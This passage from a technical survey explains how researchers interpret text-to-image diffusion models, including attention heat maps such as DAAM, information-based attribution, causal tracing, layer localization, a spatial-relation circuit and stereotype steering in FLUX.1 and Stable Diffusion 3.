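An explanation of the text embedding applies equally to every image generated from the same prompt. With the same embedding, one seed may produce a red cube and another a blue one. The embedding may make the wrong color more likely, but the difference between the two images must come from the noise and how the denoising network processes it.

An object can be missing from the image even though the encoder represented it well. For items that FLUX.1 failed to draw, Kaplan and colleagues inserted the item's vectors into the prompt "describe [item]" and had T5's own decoder, which image models leave out, complete the text. The description was accurate in 67% of cases. For a tuba missing from the image, for example, the description was of a musical instrument played by blowing into the mouthpiece. The denoising network probably failed to draw these items. In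 the other 33%, the description was wrong or incomplete, which suggests that the encoder failed.

The reverse also happens, when tokens that carry little information about the prompt in the embedding become important later. Li and colleagues studied Qwen-Image, a diffusion transformer from Alibaba that uses a vision-language model as its encoder. The encoder wraps each prompt in a chat template, which adds five formatting tokens after it, including the marker that closes the user's turn. They averaged the vectors of these tokens over 100 prompts and substituted the averages for the real vectors in 40 other prompts. Most images hardly changed, with a median similarity of 0.99, which suggests that the embeddings of these tokens contain little that is specific to the prompt.

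Inside the denoising network, however, the formatting tokens received 76% of the attention from image tokens to text on GenEval prompts. Li and colleagues then blocked some of the information flowing to the formatting tokens for the prompt "An apple", using a version of the model that generates the image in a single step. The apple stayed largely intact when these tokens could no longer receive information from the prompt, but it disappeared within the first two blocks of the network when they could no longer receive information from the latent image. The apple's identity had passed from the word into the latent image and then into the formatting tokens, all after the encoder had finished processing the prompt.

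## Which words influenced which parts of the image

Unlike the text embedding, the cross-attention weights vary with the seed, so they may help explain why a particular image has a blue cube when the prompt asked for a red one. If a heat map of the weights for "red" covers a sphere instead of the cube, the model may have applied the colour to the wrong object. If the map covers the cube and the cube is still blue, something else probably caused the error. Both interpretations assume that attention measures influence, and the evidence for that is mixed.

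### How DAAM builds a heat map

*What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, diffusion attentive attribution maps (DAAM), which uses attention weights from a single ordinary run. The researchers had also considered two older approaches, gradients and small changes to the input. Gradients, which measure how sensitive an output is to each input, would have needed a separate backward pass for every pixel through all the denoising steps. Small changes to the input gave very different pictures in pilot experiments, which made the results difficult to compare.

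The grids of weights differ in size, because the layers near the U-Net's bottleneck work at a coarser resolution than the others. DAAM takes the weights for one word from every layer, head and step, enlarges each grid to the size of the image by smooth interpolation, and adds them up:

$$D_k[x,y] = \sum_{i,j,\ell} \tilde F^{(i)}_{j,\ell,k}[x,y]$$

Here $\tilde F$ is the enlarged weight for word $k$ at the point $(x,y)$, in layer $i$, step $j$ and head $\ell$. The sum $D_k$ is the heat map. To turn it into a mask, DAAM keeps only the points that reach a chosen fraction $\tau$ (tau) of the map's highest value:

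$$D_k[x,y] \;\ge\; \tau \max_{x',y'} D_k[x',y']$$

Take an image of two by two points and three grids for the word "cube". The third comes from a coarse layer with a single position, whose weight of 0.2 spreads over all four points:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.2\\0.3&0.1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.1\\0.2&0.1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.2\\0.2&0.2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.3&0.5\\0.7&0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

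With $\tau = 0.4$ the cut-off is 0.4 × 1.3 = 0.52, and the mask consists of the two points on the left. With $\tau = 0.3$ the cut-off drops to 0.39 and the mask covers the whole image. The cut-off is relative to the word's own maximum, so every word gets a mask, even one with low weights everywhere.

Park and Jang (2024), in *I²AM*, apply the same kind of sum to models that work from a reference picture instead of a text.

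### How well the maps match the objects

Tang and colleagues first tested whether the mask for a noun falls on the object it names. They generated 100 images from MS-COCO captions and another 100 from captions whose nouns they had swapped at random, so that the scenes were unlikely to resemble the training data. Two annotators outlined every object by hand. The score is intersection over union, which is the area the mask and outline share divided by the total area they cover. In the toy example, if the cube covers three points and the mask consists of two of them, the score is 2/3, or 67%.

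The table gives average scores in per cent. "80 classes" means the object types that MS-COCO labels.

| Method | Captions, 80 classes | Captions, all nouns | Swapped nouns, 80 classes | Swapped nouns, all nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Former, trained on outlines of the 80 classes | 84.0 | 32.5 | 80.0 | 36.7 |
| CLIPSeg, trained on outlines, accepts any word | 78.6 | 71.6 | 74.6 | 70.9 |
| DAAM, threshold 0.4 | 64.8 | 60.7 | 60.8 | 58.3 |
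| STEGO, trained without outlines | 35.8 | 53.6 | 42.9 | 54.5 |
| Mask covering the whole image | 20.4 | 21.1 | 19.5 | 19.3 |

DAAM does well for a method that was not trained to outline objects, although it has an advantage over STEGO because it uses the prompt. Tang and colleagues write that 0.4 was the best threshold throughout, but 0.3 scored slightly higher in the last column, at 58.9.

Words such as "running" have no outline, so Tang and colleagues had people rate the maps for other parts of speech. They drew 200 words from each of 14 parts of speech, and three raters judged each map on a five-point scale from "bad" to "excellent". Raters found many words, such as "the", too abstract to judge, which left six parts of speech. Maps for nouns, proper nouns, verbs and adjectives averaged about "good", and those for numerals and adverbs were closer to "fair". Tang and colleagues concede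 that several different maps could suit the same word. A map for "quickly" might suit "running" equally well.

Park, Ko and colleagues (2026) refined this method in *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* by using only some of the 128 cross-attention heads in Stable Diffusion 1.4. To find the heads most relevant to animals, they compared how much attention each head gave to words for 34 concepts during random image generations, and counted how often the animal word received the most. They then generated 100 pictures from prompts like "photo of a monkey". At a threshold of 0.4, the 30 most relevant heads scored 77.7%, all heads together 75.4%, and the 30 least relevant 61.7%.

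The gain over DAAM depends on the number of heads used. The score was 70.0% with 20 heads and 74.1% with 40, both below DAAM, and Park and colleagues chose 30 using the same 100 pictures. The reference outlines were also drawn by another model, not a person. The large gap between the most and least relevant heads is more convincing. Separating the heads can also distinguish meanings that are combined when all the heads are summed. For "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk", the model drew both an animal and a computer mouse. The animal heads' map for "mouse" covered only the animal, the electronics heads' map covered only the device, and DAAM's map covered both.

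### Similar nouns and spreading adjectives

Tang and colleagues used DAAM to study two kinds of mistake, the first of which involves similar nouns. They generated 1,000 images, half from prompts with two nouns from the same category, such as "a giraffe and a zebra", and half from prompts with unrelated nouns, such as "a cake and a bus". Annotators found both objects in 52% of the images for similar nouns and 61% of those for unrelated nouns. The two words' masks overlapped by 46.7% for similar nouns and 22.9% for unrelated ones. Between 72% and 78% of the images were correct when the overlap was low, compared with 10% to 36% when it was high.

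Overlapping attention could equally be the cause of the failure or a result of it. If the image contains only a giraffe, DAAM still produces a mask for "zebra", and that mask is likely to fall on the giraffe because it is the most zebra-like part of the image.

The second mistake is that adjectives spread beyond the objects they describe. In 1,000 images generated from MS-COCO captions, an adjective's mask covered on average 77.6% of the noun's mask, while the noun's mask covered only 62.4% of the adjective's. For comparison, even the masks of unrelated words in the same prompt overlapped by 47.5%.

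Tang and colleagues tested whether an adjective also affects objects it doesn't describe. They changed the adjective and held all the attention maps fixed, which keeps the layout the same. In a prompt for a "rusty" shovel in "a clean shed", replacing "rusty" with "metallic" or "wooden" also turned the shed grey or wooden. Changing the colour of a car also changed the tint of the street.

So the adjective does influence the background, but how it does so is less certain. "Shed" comes after "wooden" in the prompt, so CLIP's encoder may already have put some of the meaning of "wooden" into the vector for "shed". The background could then turn wooden through the attention to "shed", and DAAM would attribute this to "shed". In the same way, the vectors for "cube" and "sphere" in "a red cube on a blue sphere" could both contain some of the meaning of "red", and the map for "red" would not show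 it.

### Why an attention weight is not a share of influence

DAAM uses only the attention weights and leaves out the value vectors they multiply. Suppose a position gives "red" a weight of 0.9 and "sphere" a weight of 0.1, but the value vector of "red" has a size of 0.1 and that of "sphere" has a size of 5. Then "red" contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and "sphere" contributes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The heat map shows "red" as nine times as strong as "sphere", although "sphere" contributes more than five times as much.

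Multiplying the attention weights by the values would correct this within one layer. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) splits up layer outputs in this way for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. With the attention weights held fixed, a layer's output to the image is exactly the sum of each head's contributions from each group of tokens, plus a constant. But later layers may amplify a contribution, cancel it or leave it unused, and guidance then exaggerates whatever remains of the prompt's effect. DAAM adds up weights over all layers and steps, so it treats a weight as equally important wherever it occurs.

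Comparing a map with object outlines tests its plausibility, meaning whether it falls where a person would expect. It cannot establish whether the map is faithful, meaning whether it shows the word's actual influence. A faithful map for "cube" might score worse because it extends to the cube's shadow or leaves out a side that the network filled in from the surrounding shapes. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) accordingly treats attention maps as a useful signal for attribution but not as true object masks.

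A map can match an object even when the word had no influence on the image. *BiasMap* (2025) uses a variant of DAAM called OVAM to look for social biases. OVAM matches the queries from a finished run with keys from a different text, so it can draw a map for a word that was never in the prompt. If a picture of an office contains a plant that the prompt didn't mention, OVAM can still locate it, although the word "plant" cannot have caused it. The map shows where the image's queries match the word's key, and DAAM's maps are based on the same kind of match.

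### Changing the maps changes the layout

The best evidence in favour of attention comes from an intervention. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, generate two images with the same seed, one from the original prompt and one from an edited prompt. In the second run they replace the attention weights with those from the first and keep the new prompt's values:

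$$\text{output} = M_{\text{old}}\,V_{\text{new}}$$

$M_{\text{old}}$ is the table of weights from the original prompt, and $V_{\text{new}}$ is the table of values from the edited one. Changing "lemon cake" to "pumpkin cake" in this way kept the cake's shape and position and turned the lemons in the background into pumpkins. With the same seed but without the old weights, the new prompt gave a completely different composition. Transferring the weights for a single word, "butterfly", kept the butterfly as it was while everything around it changed.

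The weights can even overrule the prompt. When the edited prompt asked for a car instead of a bicycle, and the bicycle's weights stayed in place for the whole run, the result was still a bicycle. Hertz and colleagues therefore use the old weights only for the first part of the run, when the layout forms:

$$M_{\text{used}} = \begin{cases} M_{\text{new}} & \text{if } t < \tau \\ M_{\text{old}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

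The step number $t$ counts down during generation, and $\tau$ here marks the step at which the new weights take over.

A third kind of edit multiplies one word's attention weights by a factor between −2 and 2. This made a ball more or less fluffy and changed the amount of snow on a mountain. So the weights affect how strongly a word influences the image, as well as where. But the softmax never produces negative weights, so negative factors put the network into a state it cannot reach by itself.

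In these edits, the weights mostly determine where things go, and the values mostly determine what they are. *A Survey of Multimodal-Guided Image Editing with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) also describes this division. This only partly answers the objection about values. Hertz and colleagues show that the full set of weights, kept separate for each head, has a causal effect on layout, but they do not show that DAAM's sum for one word measures that word's share. Their evidence also consists of example pictures from Google's Imagen, which denoises pixels instead of a latent image. Tang and colleagues' experiment with the shovel and the car uses the same technique and indicates that it also works in Stable Diffusion 2.0.

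### Measuring what a word adds

Another approach is to ignore attention and compare the network's predictions with and without a word. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, did this with Stable Diffusion 2.1. They add noise to a finished latent image, let the network predict the noise once with the full prompt and once with the word left out, and square the difference at every position. Repeating this over many noise levels gives

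$$i_j(x; y \mid c) = \tfrac12 \int \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\Big[\big(\hat\epsilon_\alpha(x_\alpha \mid c) - \hat\epsilon_\alpha(x_\alpha \mid y, c)\big)_j^2\Big]\, d\alpha$$

where $x$ is the latent image, $x_\alpha$ the same image with noise, $y$ the word, $c$ the rest of the prompt, $j$ a position and $\alpha$ (alpha) the noise level. In information theory, this quantity is the conditional mutual information between the word and that position, provided the network predicts noise as well as any predictor could. Real networks only come close to that.

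Kong and colleagues then checked which measure predicts the effect of an edit. They ran the denoising process backwards from each real photograph to find noise that reproduces it, left a word out of the caption, and generated the picture again. In a photograph of a woman in a hospital bed, the attention map for "bed" highlighted the bed, yet the picture hardly changed when they removed the word. The conditional information of "bed" was low because the rest of the caption already implied a bed.

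Over a set of such edits, information predicted how much the whole image changed much better than attention did. For individual pixels, the two predicted change about equally well when it was local, and both did badly when a small edit altered the whole scene. Low information reliably meant a small effect, but high information did not show what the effect would be.

The same paper also tests how well the two measures outline objects in real photographs. Attention scored 34.5% to 35.4%, depending on the number of steps, and information scored 32.3% to 33.6%. Information better predicts the effect of removing a word but is slightly worse at outlining objects, which is strong evidence that the outline test does not measure influence.

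The comparison of edits favors conditional information, which measures how the noise prediction changes when a word is missing and so has a natural advantage in predicting how the picture changes when the same word is missing. The hospital example also doesn't show how the network drew the bed in the original run. It may well have used the word "bed", then relied on "hospital" instead when "bed" was removed. In that case, "bed" contributed to the original picture even though it wasn't necessary for drawing a bed.

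### Splitting information between two words

Zawar, Dewan and colleagues (2024), in *DiffusionPID*, address this overlap between words. Also using Stable Diffusion 2.1, they split the information that two words give about a position into four parts:

$$i(y_1,y_2;x) = r + u_1 + u_2 + s$$

The redundancy $r$ is the information both words provide, $u_1$ and $u_2$ are what each provides alone, and the synergy $s$ is what only the combination provides. In "he swung a baseball bat", "baseball" and "bat" have high synergy because together they indicate the sports equipment rather than the animal. For a prompt with "coworker" and "mole", the model drew the animal instead of a spy, and the synergy was low.

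The calculation needs the information $i_1$ and $i_2$ that each word gives by itself. It also needs each word's surprisal $h$, the negative logarithm of its probability, which Zawar and colleagues take from the language model BERT:

$$r = \min(h_1, h_2) - \min(h_1 - i_1,\; h_2 - i_2), \qquad u_1 = i_1 - r, \qquad u_2 = i_2 - r$$

Suppose "bed" has a surprisal of 6 and "mattress" has a surprisal of 9. At some position, they give 2 and 3 units of information, respectively, which leaves surprisals of 4 and 6. The redundancy is 6 − min(4, 6) = 2, so "bed" gives no unique information and "mattress" gives 1 unit. If the two words together give 4 units, the remaining 1 is synergy.

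Zawar and colleagues interpret high redundancy as a sign that the model treats two words as the same thing. They found it for "bed" and "mattress" and for "cube" and "cuboid". They also found it where the model had merged similar objects, such as a cat and an elephant, which fits the problem with similar nouns that Tang and colleagues described.

But the formula does not fully support this reading. If "mattress" gave no information in the example, the redundancy would be 6 − min(4, 9), still 2, and the part unique to "mattress" would be −2. The redundancy can never fall below the information from the more common word, so a bright redundancy map alone does not prove that two words share anything. The same caution applies to the paper's study of stereotypes, in which "doctor" had a normalized redundancy of 0.871 with "male" and 0.090 with "female", because these values depend partly on BERT's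 estimate of how common each word is.

Their examples of removing words are better evidence. In a picture generated from a prompt with a mouse and a laptop, the redundancy was high around the mouse, and the part unique to "mouse" was low. Removing "mouse" changed the picture little, whereas removing "laptop" changed it drastically. DAAM's map for "mouse" was bright, which would have led a user to expect a large change. However, these are selected cases. The method also handles only two phrases at a time, and it needs the model's noise predictions, whereas tests that change the prompt need only the resulting picture.

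### Tracing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for explaining neural networks, starts from the output and works back to the input. Each unit in a layer passes its relevance to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. In the basic version, if two units contributed 3 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 8, they receive 6 and 2. If they contributed 3 and −1, the total contribution is 2, and they receive 12 and −4. Unlike an attention weight, the score can therefore show that a word worked against the result. When contributions almost cancel, the scores become very large, so practical versions need a correction.

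*Integrating Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Stable Diffusion for Enhanced Interpretability* (Auman, Bhati and colleagues, 2025) presents a web page that applies the technique to Stable Diffusion. The page stores the activations of a run and goes back through the U-Net one step at a time, using the relevance of the latent image at each step as the starting point for the step before. For "A photo of a cat sitting on a window sill", the words "cat" and "sitting" had the highest scores by the end of the run, while "photo" and "window" had little relevance.

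In principle this goes further than DAAM, since it accounts for the values and the layers after each attention layer. But the result depends on the rule for dividing relevance, and the finding that "window" hardly mattered in a picture with a window needs checking. Auman and colleagues evaluated the page with 35 people, mostly students. The participants' average rating of their own understanding of how Stable Diffusion generates images rose from about 2 to 3.8 out of 5. This is a good result for a teaching tool, but it does not show whether removing "cat" would change the picture more than removing "window".

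### Heat maps for diffusion transformers

One can still extract the weights that link the image to the text from a diffusion transformer's joint attention, as *ELBO-T2IAlign* (2025) does for Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5. The resulting map is harder to interpret than in a U-Net because the text tokens change from layer to layer. In Qwen-Image, for example, a map for the word "apple" would miss the attention that goes to the formatting tokens.

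*ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) draws maps for FLUX.1 Schnell differently. The user lists single-token concepts, such as "cat", "grass" and "sky", and T5 encodes them. These concept tokens then pass through the network alongside the prompt and image tokens. They use the same learned matrices as the prompt tokens and collect information from the image tokens and from each other. The prompt and image tokens take no information from them, so the picture stays the same.

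The map does not come from the attention weights. It compares the outputs of the attention layer, which already combine weights and values:

$$\phi = \mathrm{softmax}\big(o_x\, o_c^{T}\big)$$

Here $o_x$ contains the output vectors of the image tokens and $o_c$ those of the concepts. For each image token, the softmax divides a total of 1 among the concepts, and the final map is an average over several layers.

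Helbling and colleagues tested ConceptAttention on 4,276 real photographs, each with one main object. They added a medium amount of noise to each photograph's latent image before passing it through the network. ConceptAttention's overlap with the objects' outlines was 71.0%, compared with 59.9% for the same model's raw attention weights, 64.6% for DAAM with SDXL and 47.6% for DAAM with Stable Diffusion 2. The difference was greater for photographs with several kinds of object, where ConceptAttention scored 51.4%, raw attention 27.0% and DAAM with SDXL 11.0%.

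Using the outputs was essential. When Helbling and colleagues compared the value vectors alone, the score on the first set fell to 29.7%. Letting the concepts exchange information with each other also helped, as the score was 62.0% without it.

A concept's map depends on the other concepts in the list. If an image token has a score of 2 for "cube" and 0 for "background", the softmax gives "cube" 0.88. Adding "box" with a score of 2 lowers this to 0.47, although the image is the same.

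ConceptAttention gives the sharpest maps for a diffusion transformer among the methods discussed here, but it measures something different from DAAM. Concept tokens are designed not to influence the image, and the test used real photographs rather than generated images. The maps show that FLUX.1 has information about where each object is, so they are similar to a probe's readout but require no training. To find out whether the word "red" made the cube red, one would still have to change the word or the activations and generate the image again.

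### Better images with weaker maps

A heat map might help a radiologist judge whether a model has linked a disease's name to the right part of the body. In *Trade-Offs in Fine-Tuned Diffusion Models between Accuracy and Interpretability*, Dombrowski, Reynaud and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on about 163,000 chest X-rays with their radiology reports. In one version they trained the text encoder along with the denoising network, as was usual, and in the other they froze the text encoder. They then averaged the attention maps for the disease's name and compared them with boxes that radiologists had approved.

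| Model | Image quality (FID, lower is better) | Match between map and box (AUC) | Brightest point inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 237.6 | 60.6% | 5.7% |
| Trained text encoder | 61.9 | 54% | 10% |
| Frozen text encoder | 75.5 | 79% | 45% |

FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones. The AUC is the probability that a random point inside the box has a higher value than a random point outside it, so 50% is chance. Training the text encoder made the generated X-rays more realistic, but the maps for the disease names were hardly better than chance.

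Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the model with the trained encoder has no real understanding of the diseases and relies on accidental features of the images. Their results suggest instead that information about the disease moved from its name to the end token, so that a map for the name no longer showed it. In that model, the end token located the disease fairly well even though the name did not. A separate classifier also recognised the requested disease about equally well in both models' images, with an average AUC of 77.3% for the trained encoder and 77.1% for the frozen one.

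The trade-off did not appear when Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on ordinary photographs from MS-COCO. The frozen encoder gave both better images (an FID of 19.4 against 25.0) and slightly better maps (91.5% against 90.1%).

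## Which components of the denoising network cause a feature

A heat map shows where in the image a word seems to act, but not which of the network's many layers and attention heads produce the effect. To identify them, researchers intervene on one component at a time, but the results are easy to misread.

### Causal tracing

Causal tracing comes from research on language models. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted it to Stable Diffusion 1.4. For a prompt such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", it takes three runs:

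1. The clean run uses the ordinary prompt, and the researchers record the activations of each layer.
2. The corrupted run adds random noise to the vectors for "Van Gogh", so the house loses its style.
3. The restored run repeats the corrupted run, but the researchers copy one layer's activations from the clean run at every denoising step.

If the style returns, that layer's activations are enough to produce it. Basu and colleagues measure the return with CLIP scores:

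$$\text{effect}(a) = \big|\,\mathrm{CLIP}(x_a, c) - \mathrm{CLIP}(x_{\text{corr}}, c)\,\big|$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $x_{\text{corr}}$ the corrupted image and $x_a$ the image with layer $a$ restored. Suppose the clean image scores 0.30, the corrupted one 0.18 and the restored one 0.27. The effect is 0.09, which is three quarters of the 0.12 lost to corruption. As written, the formula also gives a high value to a layer that makes the image worse. In practice the paper avoids this problem by ranking layers by the score of the restored image.

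Basu and colleagues used people's judgements of the restored images for ten prompts per attribute to set a cut-off score for calling a layer causal. They then traced objects, styles, colours and actions with 1,344 prompts. The colour prompts name only one object, as in "a blue car", so they don't test whether the model puts two colours on the right objects.

### What tracing found in Stable Diffusion

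Many layers in the U-Net could restore an attribute, but which ones did so depended on the attribute. Most were in the half that enlarges the array. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colours or actions, and the cross-attention layer at the bottleneck restored only actions. A ResNet block, a group of convolutions that adds its result to its own input, restored objects. The other cross-attention layers mattered little, which is surprising because the prompt enters the U-Net through cross-attention.

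Basu and colleagues also restored the activations of one ResNet block while replacing the whole text embedding with noise in every later cross-attention layer, and the objects still appeared. They conclude that the U-Net's knowledge of visual attributes is distributed over many components. But a ResNet block passes on what earlier layers have computed, so its restored activations may already contain a partly formed object, such as an apple. A successful restoration therefore shows that information about this apple passes through the block, but not that the block's weights store the model's knowledge of what apples look like.

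In the text encoder, only the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the subject ("Gogh" in the example), restored the attributes. Stable Diffusion 2.1 gave the same result. Later layers may fail to restore them partly because the end token has by then already collected information from the noisy version of the subject.

Basu and colleagues used this location to edit the model. They change one matrix $W$ in the first self-attention layer so that "Van Gogh" produces the output that "painting" used to produce:

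$$\min_{W} \sum_{i} \lVert W k_i - v_i \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \lVert W - W_{\text{old}} \rVert^2$$

Each $k_i$ is the matrix's input for a phrase to be replaced, and $v_i$ is the old matrix's output for the replacement. The second term keeps the new matrix close to the old one, and $\lambda$ sets how close. The exact solution takes less than a second to compute. The same edit failed in all 11 later self-attention layers, but in the first layer it removed 50 artists' styles at once, lowering the average CLIP score between the images and the artists' names from 0.29 to 0.21.

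However, the prompt "Starry Night painting" still produced a Van Gogh, and a model edited to replace the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal still drew the tower in scenes of Paris. The edit had changed the input the U-Net receives for certain words, but the U-Net could still draw the tower.

### Swapping the prompt in a few layers

The method did not work as well on other models. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) found no single decisive place in the text encoders of SDXL and DeepFloyd. Only about 5% of the layers in SDXL's U-Net could restore an attribute, and no layer in DeepFloyd's U-Net did so strongly.

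The researchers therefore tried a different intervention, called LocoGen. They give a few adjacent cross-attention layers the prompt "a house in the style of a painting", while the others still receive "a house in the style of Van Gogh". If the style disappears from the image, they call those few the controlling layers. They try every position in the network to find the smallest group of layers that removes the style.

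In Stable Diffusion 1.5, groups of cross-attention layers starting at layer 6 controlled objects and facts (such as who the British monarch is), and a group starting at layer 8 controlled style. In SDXL, which has 70 cross-attention layers, a few layers starting at layer 45 controlled style and facts, and a few starting at layer 15 controlled objects. Five people compared 132 pairs of images from four models and confirmed the change in 92.58% of judgements. In DeepFloyd, the location depended on the prompt, with layer 12 for Van Gogh and layer 16 for Monet.

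The paper's list of layers for Stable Diffusion 1.5 numbers key and value matrices separately. If the results use the same numbering, the two "layers" that control style are the key and value matrices of a single cross-attention layer.

OpenJourney, a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on pictures from the image generator Midjourney, had the same controlling layers as version 1.5. Basu and colleagues infer that the locations of these layers depend more on the architecture than on the training data. But fine-tuning starts from existing weights, so OpenJourney could have inherited the locations. Stable Diffusion 2.1 has a similar U-Net but was trained separately, and its controlling layers differed from those of version 1.5, with objects controlled at layer 8 and facts at layer 7.

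### Why the two methods disagree

Tracing experiments found cross-attention mostly unimportant, but a year later LocoGen found that a few cross-attention layers control whole attributes. Both findings can be right, because tracing tests whether one component is enough to produce a feature when the rest of the run is corrupted, while LocoGen tests whether a few components are necessary when the rest is intact.

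Suppose two components, A and B, help to make the cube red:

| How A and B work | Restore only A in a corrupted run | Disable only A in an intact run |
|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | The cube turns red | The cube stays red |
| Both are necessary | The cube does not turn red | The cube loses its red |

In the first row, restoring A makes it look like the place where the model stores the colour, although restoring B would have worked as well. Disabling A makes it look irrelevant, because B compensates. In the second row, restoring A makes it look irrelevant, because B is also needed, while disabling A makes it look like the place where the colour is stored. The controlling cross-attention layers seem to fit the second row, because the image loses its style without them but they cannot restore it alone. In DeepFloyd, no single layer restores the feature, which may likewise mean that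 several layers have to work together.

Redundancy is common in these networks. The 2024 paper found several U-Net layers in Stable Diffusion 2.1 that could each restore an object without the others. Basu and colleagues note that an edit to the U-Net would have to change all of these layers.

### A circuit for spatial relations

In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) went beyond locating layers to study what they do. They trained small models on a task simple enough to analyse. Each picture shows two objects on a grey background, with a caption such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". There are three shapes, two colours and eight relations, and the two objects always differ in both shape and colour.

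The models are diffusion transformers in the style of PixArt, an open image model that still takes in text through cross-attention. The largest has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Wang and colleagues compared three ways of encoding the caption:

- T5.
- A random encoder, which gives each token a fixed random vector and adds a code for its position in the sentence.
- The same random encoder without the position code.

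In the paper's broadest evaluation, the largest models placed the objects correctly in 84% of images with the random encoder and 81% with T5, although the paper describes the accuracy as near-perfect. Without position codes, accuracy was 21%, because the network cannot determine which object the caption names first. The random encoder with position codes supplies much the same information as the position-tagged words of Spingarn and colleagues, and here too a transformer could compute the relations itself.

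With the random encoder, the relation between the objects depends mainly on two cross-attention heads. Wang and colleagues found these heads by averaging the attention between types of token across more than 10 million attention maps, for example from the first object's image tokens to the words for the relation.

Head 8 in layer 2 reads the relation. Its match score between an image position $x$ and a relation word $r$ depends on the position's code $p_x$ and the word's vector $e_r$:

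$$\text{score}(x, r) = (W_q\, p_x)^{T} (W_k\, e_r)$$

The matrices $W_q$ and $W_k$ produce queries and keys, respectively. For "above", the scores increase smoothly toward the top of the image. The map for "below and to the right" is the sum of the maps for "below" and "right". Because computing the scores requires only the position, the head works from the first denoising step, when the image is still pure noise. It marks the area where the first object should go by adding a kind of tag to the image tokens there.

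Head 3 in layer 4 then uses the tags. Tagged image tokens attend to the word for the first object's shape, such as "square", and take on its features. This head is most active from about the fourth to the eighth of 14 denoising steps.

Disabling the first head's attention to the relation words cut the accuracy of spatial relations from 67% to 33%, while disabling other heads had a negligible effect. Disabling the second head's attention to the object words cut the accuracy of shapes from 90% to 76%. Most shapes were still correct, so other components must also carry shape information. In a third test, Wang and colleagues gave the second head only position codes and the first head's output. The second head attended to "square" at the tagged positions, but showed no clear pattern without the tag. This is better evidence than disabling heads alone, because it tests how one component uses another's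 output.

### The same task with T5

With T5, the network solves the task differently. Blocking attention to the relation words had little effect, but blocking attention to the word for the second shape lowered the accuracy of shapes, colour binding and relations by 50%, because T5 has already merged the relation into that word's vector. For example, in "blue circle is to the lower left of red square", the vector for "square" also contains "lower left".

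Wang and colleagues tested this by editing the vector. They estimated the part that each relation contributes, subtracted the old relation and added a new one at three times its normal strength:

$$V'_{\text{square}} = V_{\text{square}} - V_{\text{lower left}} + 3\,V_{\text{lower right}}$$

The objects moved to match the new relation and kept their shapes and colours. This shows that the network can use this direction at triple strength, though an ordinary prompt never makes it that strong.

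The T5 version is also fragile. Adding "the" before the second object lowered its accuracy from 81% to 50%, and the first object ended up on average 34 pixels to the left of the second, in images 128 pixels wide. The small change to the second object's vector apparently affected the network as a change of relation would. The same edit raised the random-encoder model's accuracy from 84% to 86%.

### From small models to released ones

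The brittleness is probably due in large part to the training captions, which follow a few fixed patterns. A released model was trained on millions of captions with and without "the", so it should have learned to ignore the word.

The only released model in the study is PixArt-Sigma, which uses T5 and cross-attention. It is poor at spatial relations, and only eight of 30 object pairs gave results good enough to analyse. Blocking words showed that both the relation word and the object words carried spatial information, so PixArt-Sigma seems to combine the two strategies. A search of its weights found a few heads linked to spatial relations. This supports the search method but does not show that PixArt-Sigma uses the two-step circuit.

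Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 differ even more from the small models, because their text tokens change from layer to layer. Information about a relation could move from the token "on" to the token "sphere" inside the denoising network, even if T5 had kept the two separate. The small models show two ways a transformer can place a red cube on a blue sphere. Researchers can look for both in a large model, though it may use neither.

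### Layers that matter more in diffusion transformers

The evidence so far on released transformers concerns whole layers. In *FAIRFLOW*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced stereotypes in FLUX.1 Dev and Stable Diffusion 3. They generated each pair of images from the same seed, using two prompts with the same occupation but a different gender or race. They then copied one layer's output for the image tokens from the second run into the first, only during early denoising, and measured how closely the result resembled the second image.

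In FLUX.1 Dev, layers 2, 18, 26 and 54 stood out among the 57. Layers stood out less clearly in Stable Diffusion 3, where the six that Chen and colleagues selected make up a quarter of the network.

Chen and colleagues assign these layers different roles: early ones form the rough structure, middle ones take in the concept from the text, and late ones spread it over the image. This part of their account is based on attention patterns. For the middle layers, they multiply each attention weight by the size of the value vector. This corrects one weakness of ordinary heat maps, but the result is still a visible pattern. They found little attention of any kind in layer 26 and could only guess at its role.

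Chen and colleagues also found that the image tokens affect the text tokens. In Stable Diffusion 3, the text tokens of a neutral prompt, such as an occupation, drifted towards those of a stereotyped version of the prompt early in the run. When the researchers changed only the image tokens, the text tokens drifted the other way, which is good evidence of feedback between the two.

To reduce the stereotypes, they trained a steering vector for each selected layer and added it to the image tokens there. Their fairness score is 1 when all groups appear equally often and 0 when only one appears. For gender, it rose from 0.084 to 0.600 in FLUX.1 Dev, which corresponds to a change from a 96:4 split to 70:30. In Stable Diffusion 3 they also steered other layers for comparison:

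| Steering in Stable Diffusion 3 | Gender | Race | Gender and race together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 0.176 | 0.156 |
| Selected layers | 0.597 | 0.656 | 0.494 |
| Random layers | 0.430 | 0.506 | 0.398 |
| Selected layers, untrained vector | 0.090 | 0.183 | 0.134 |

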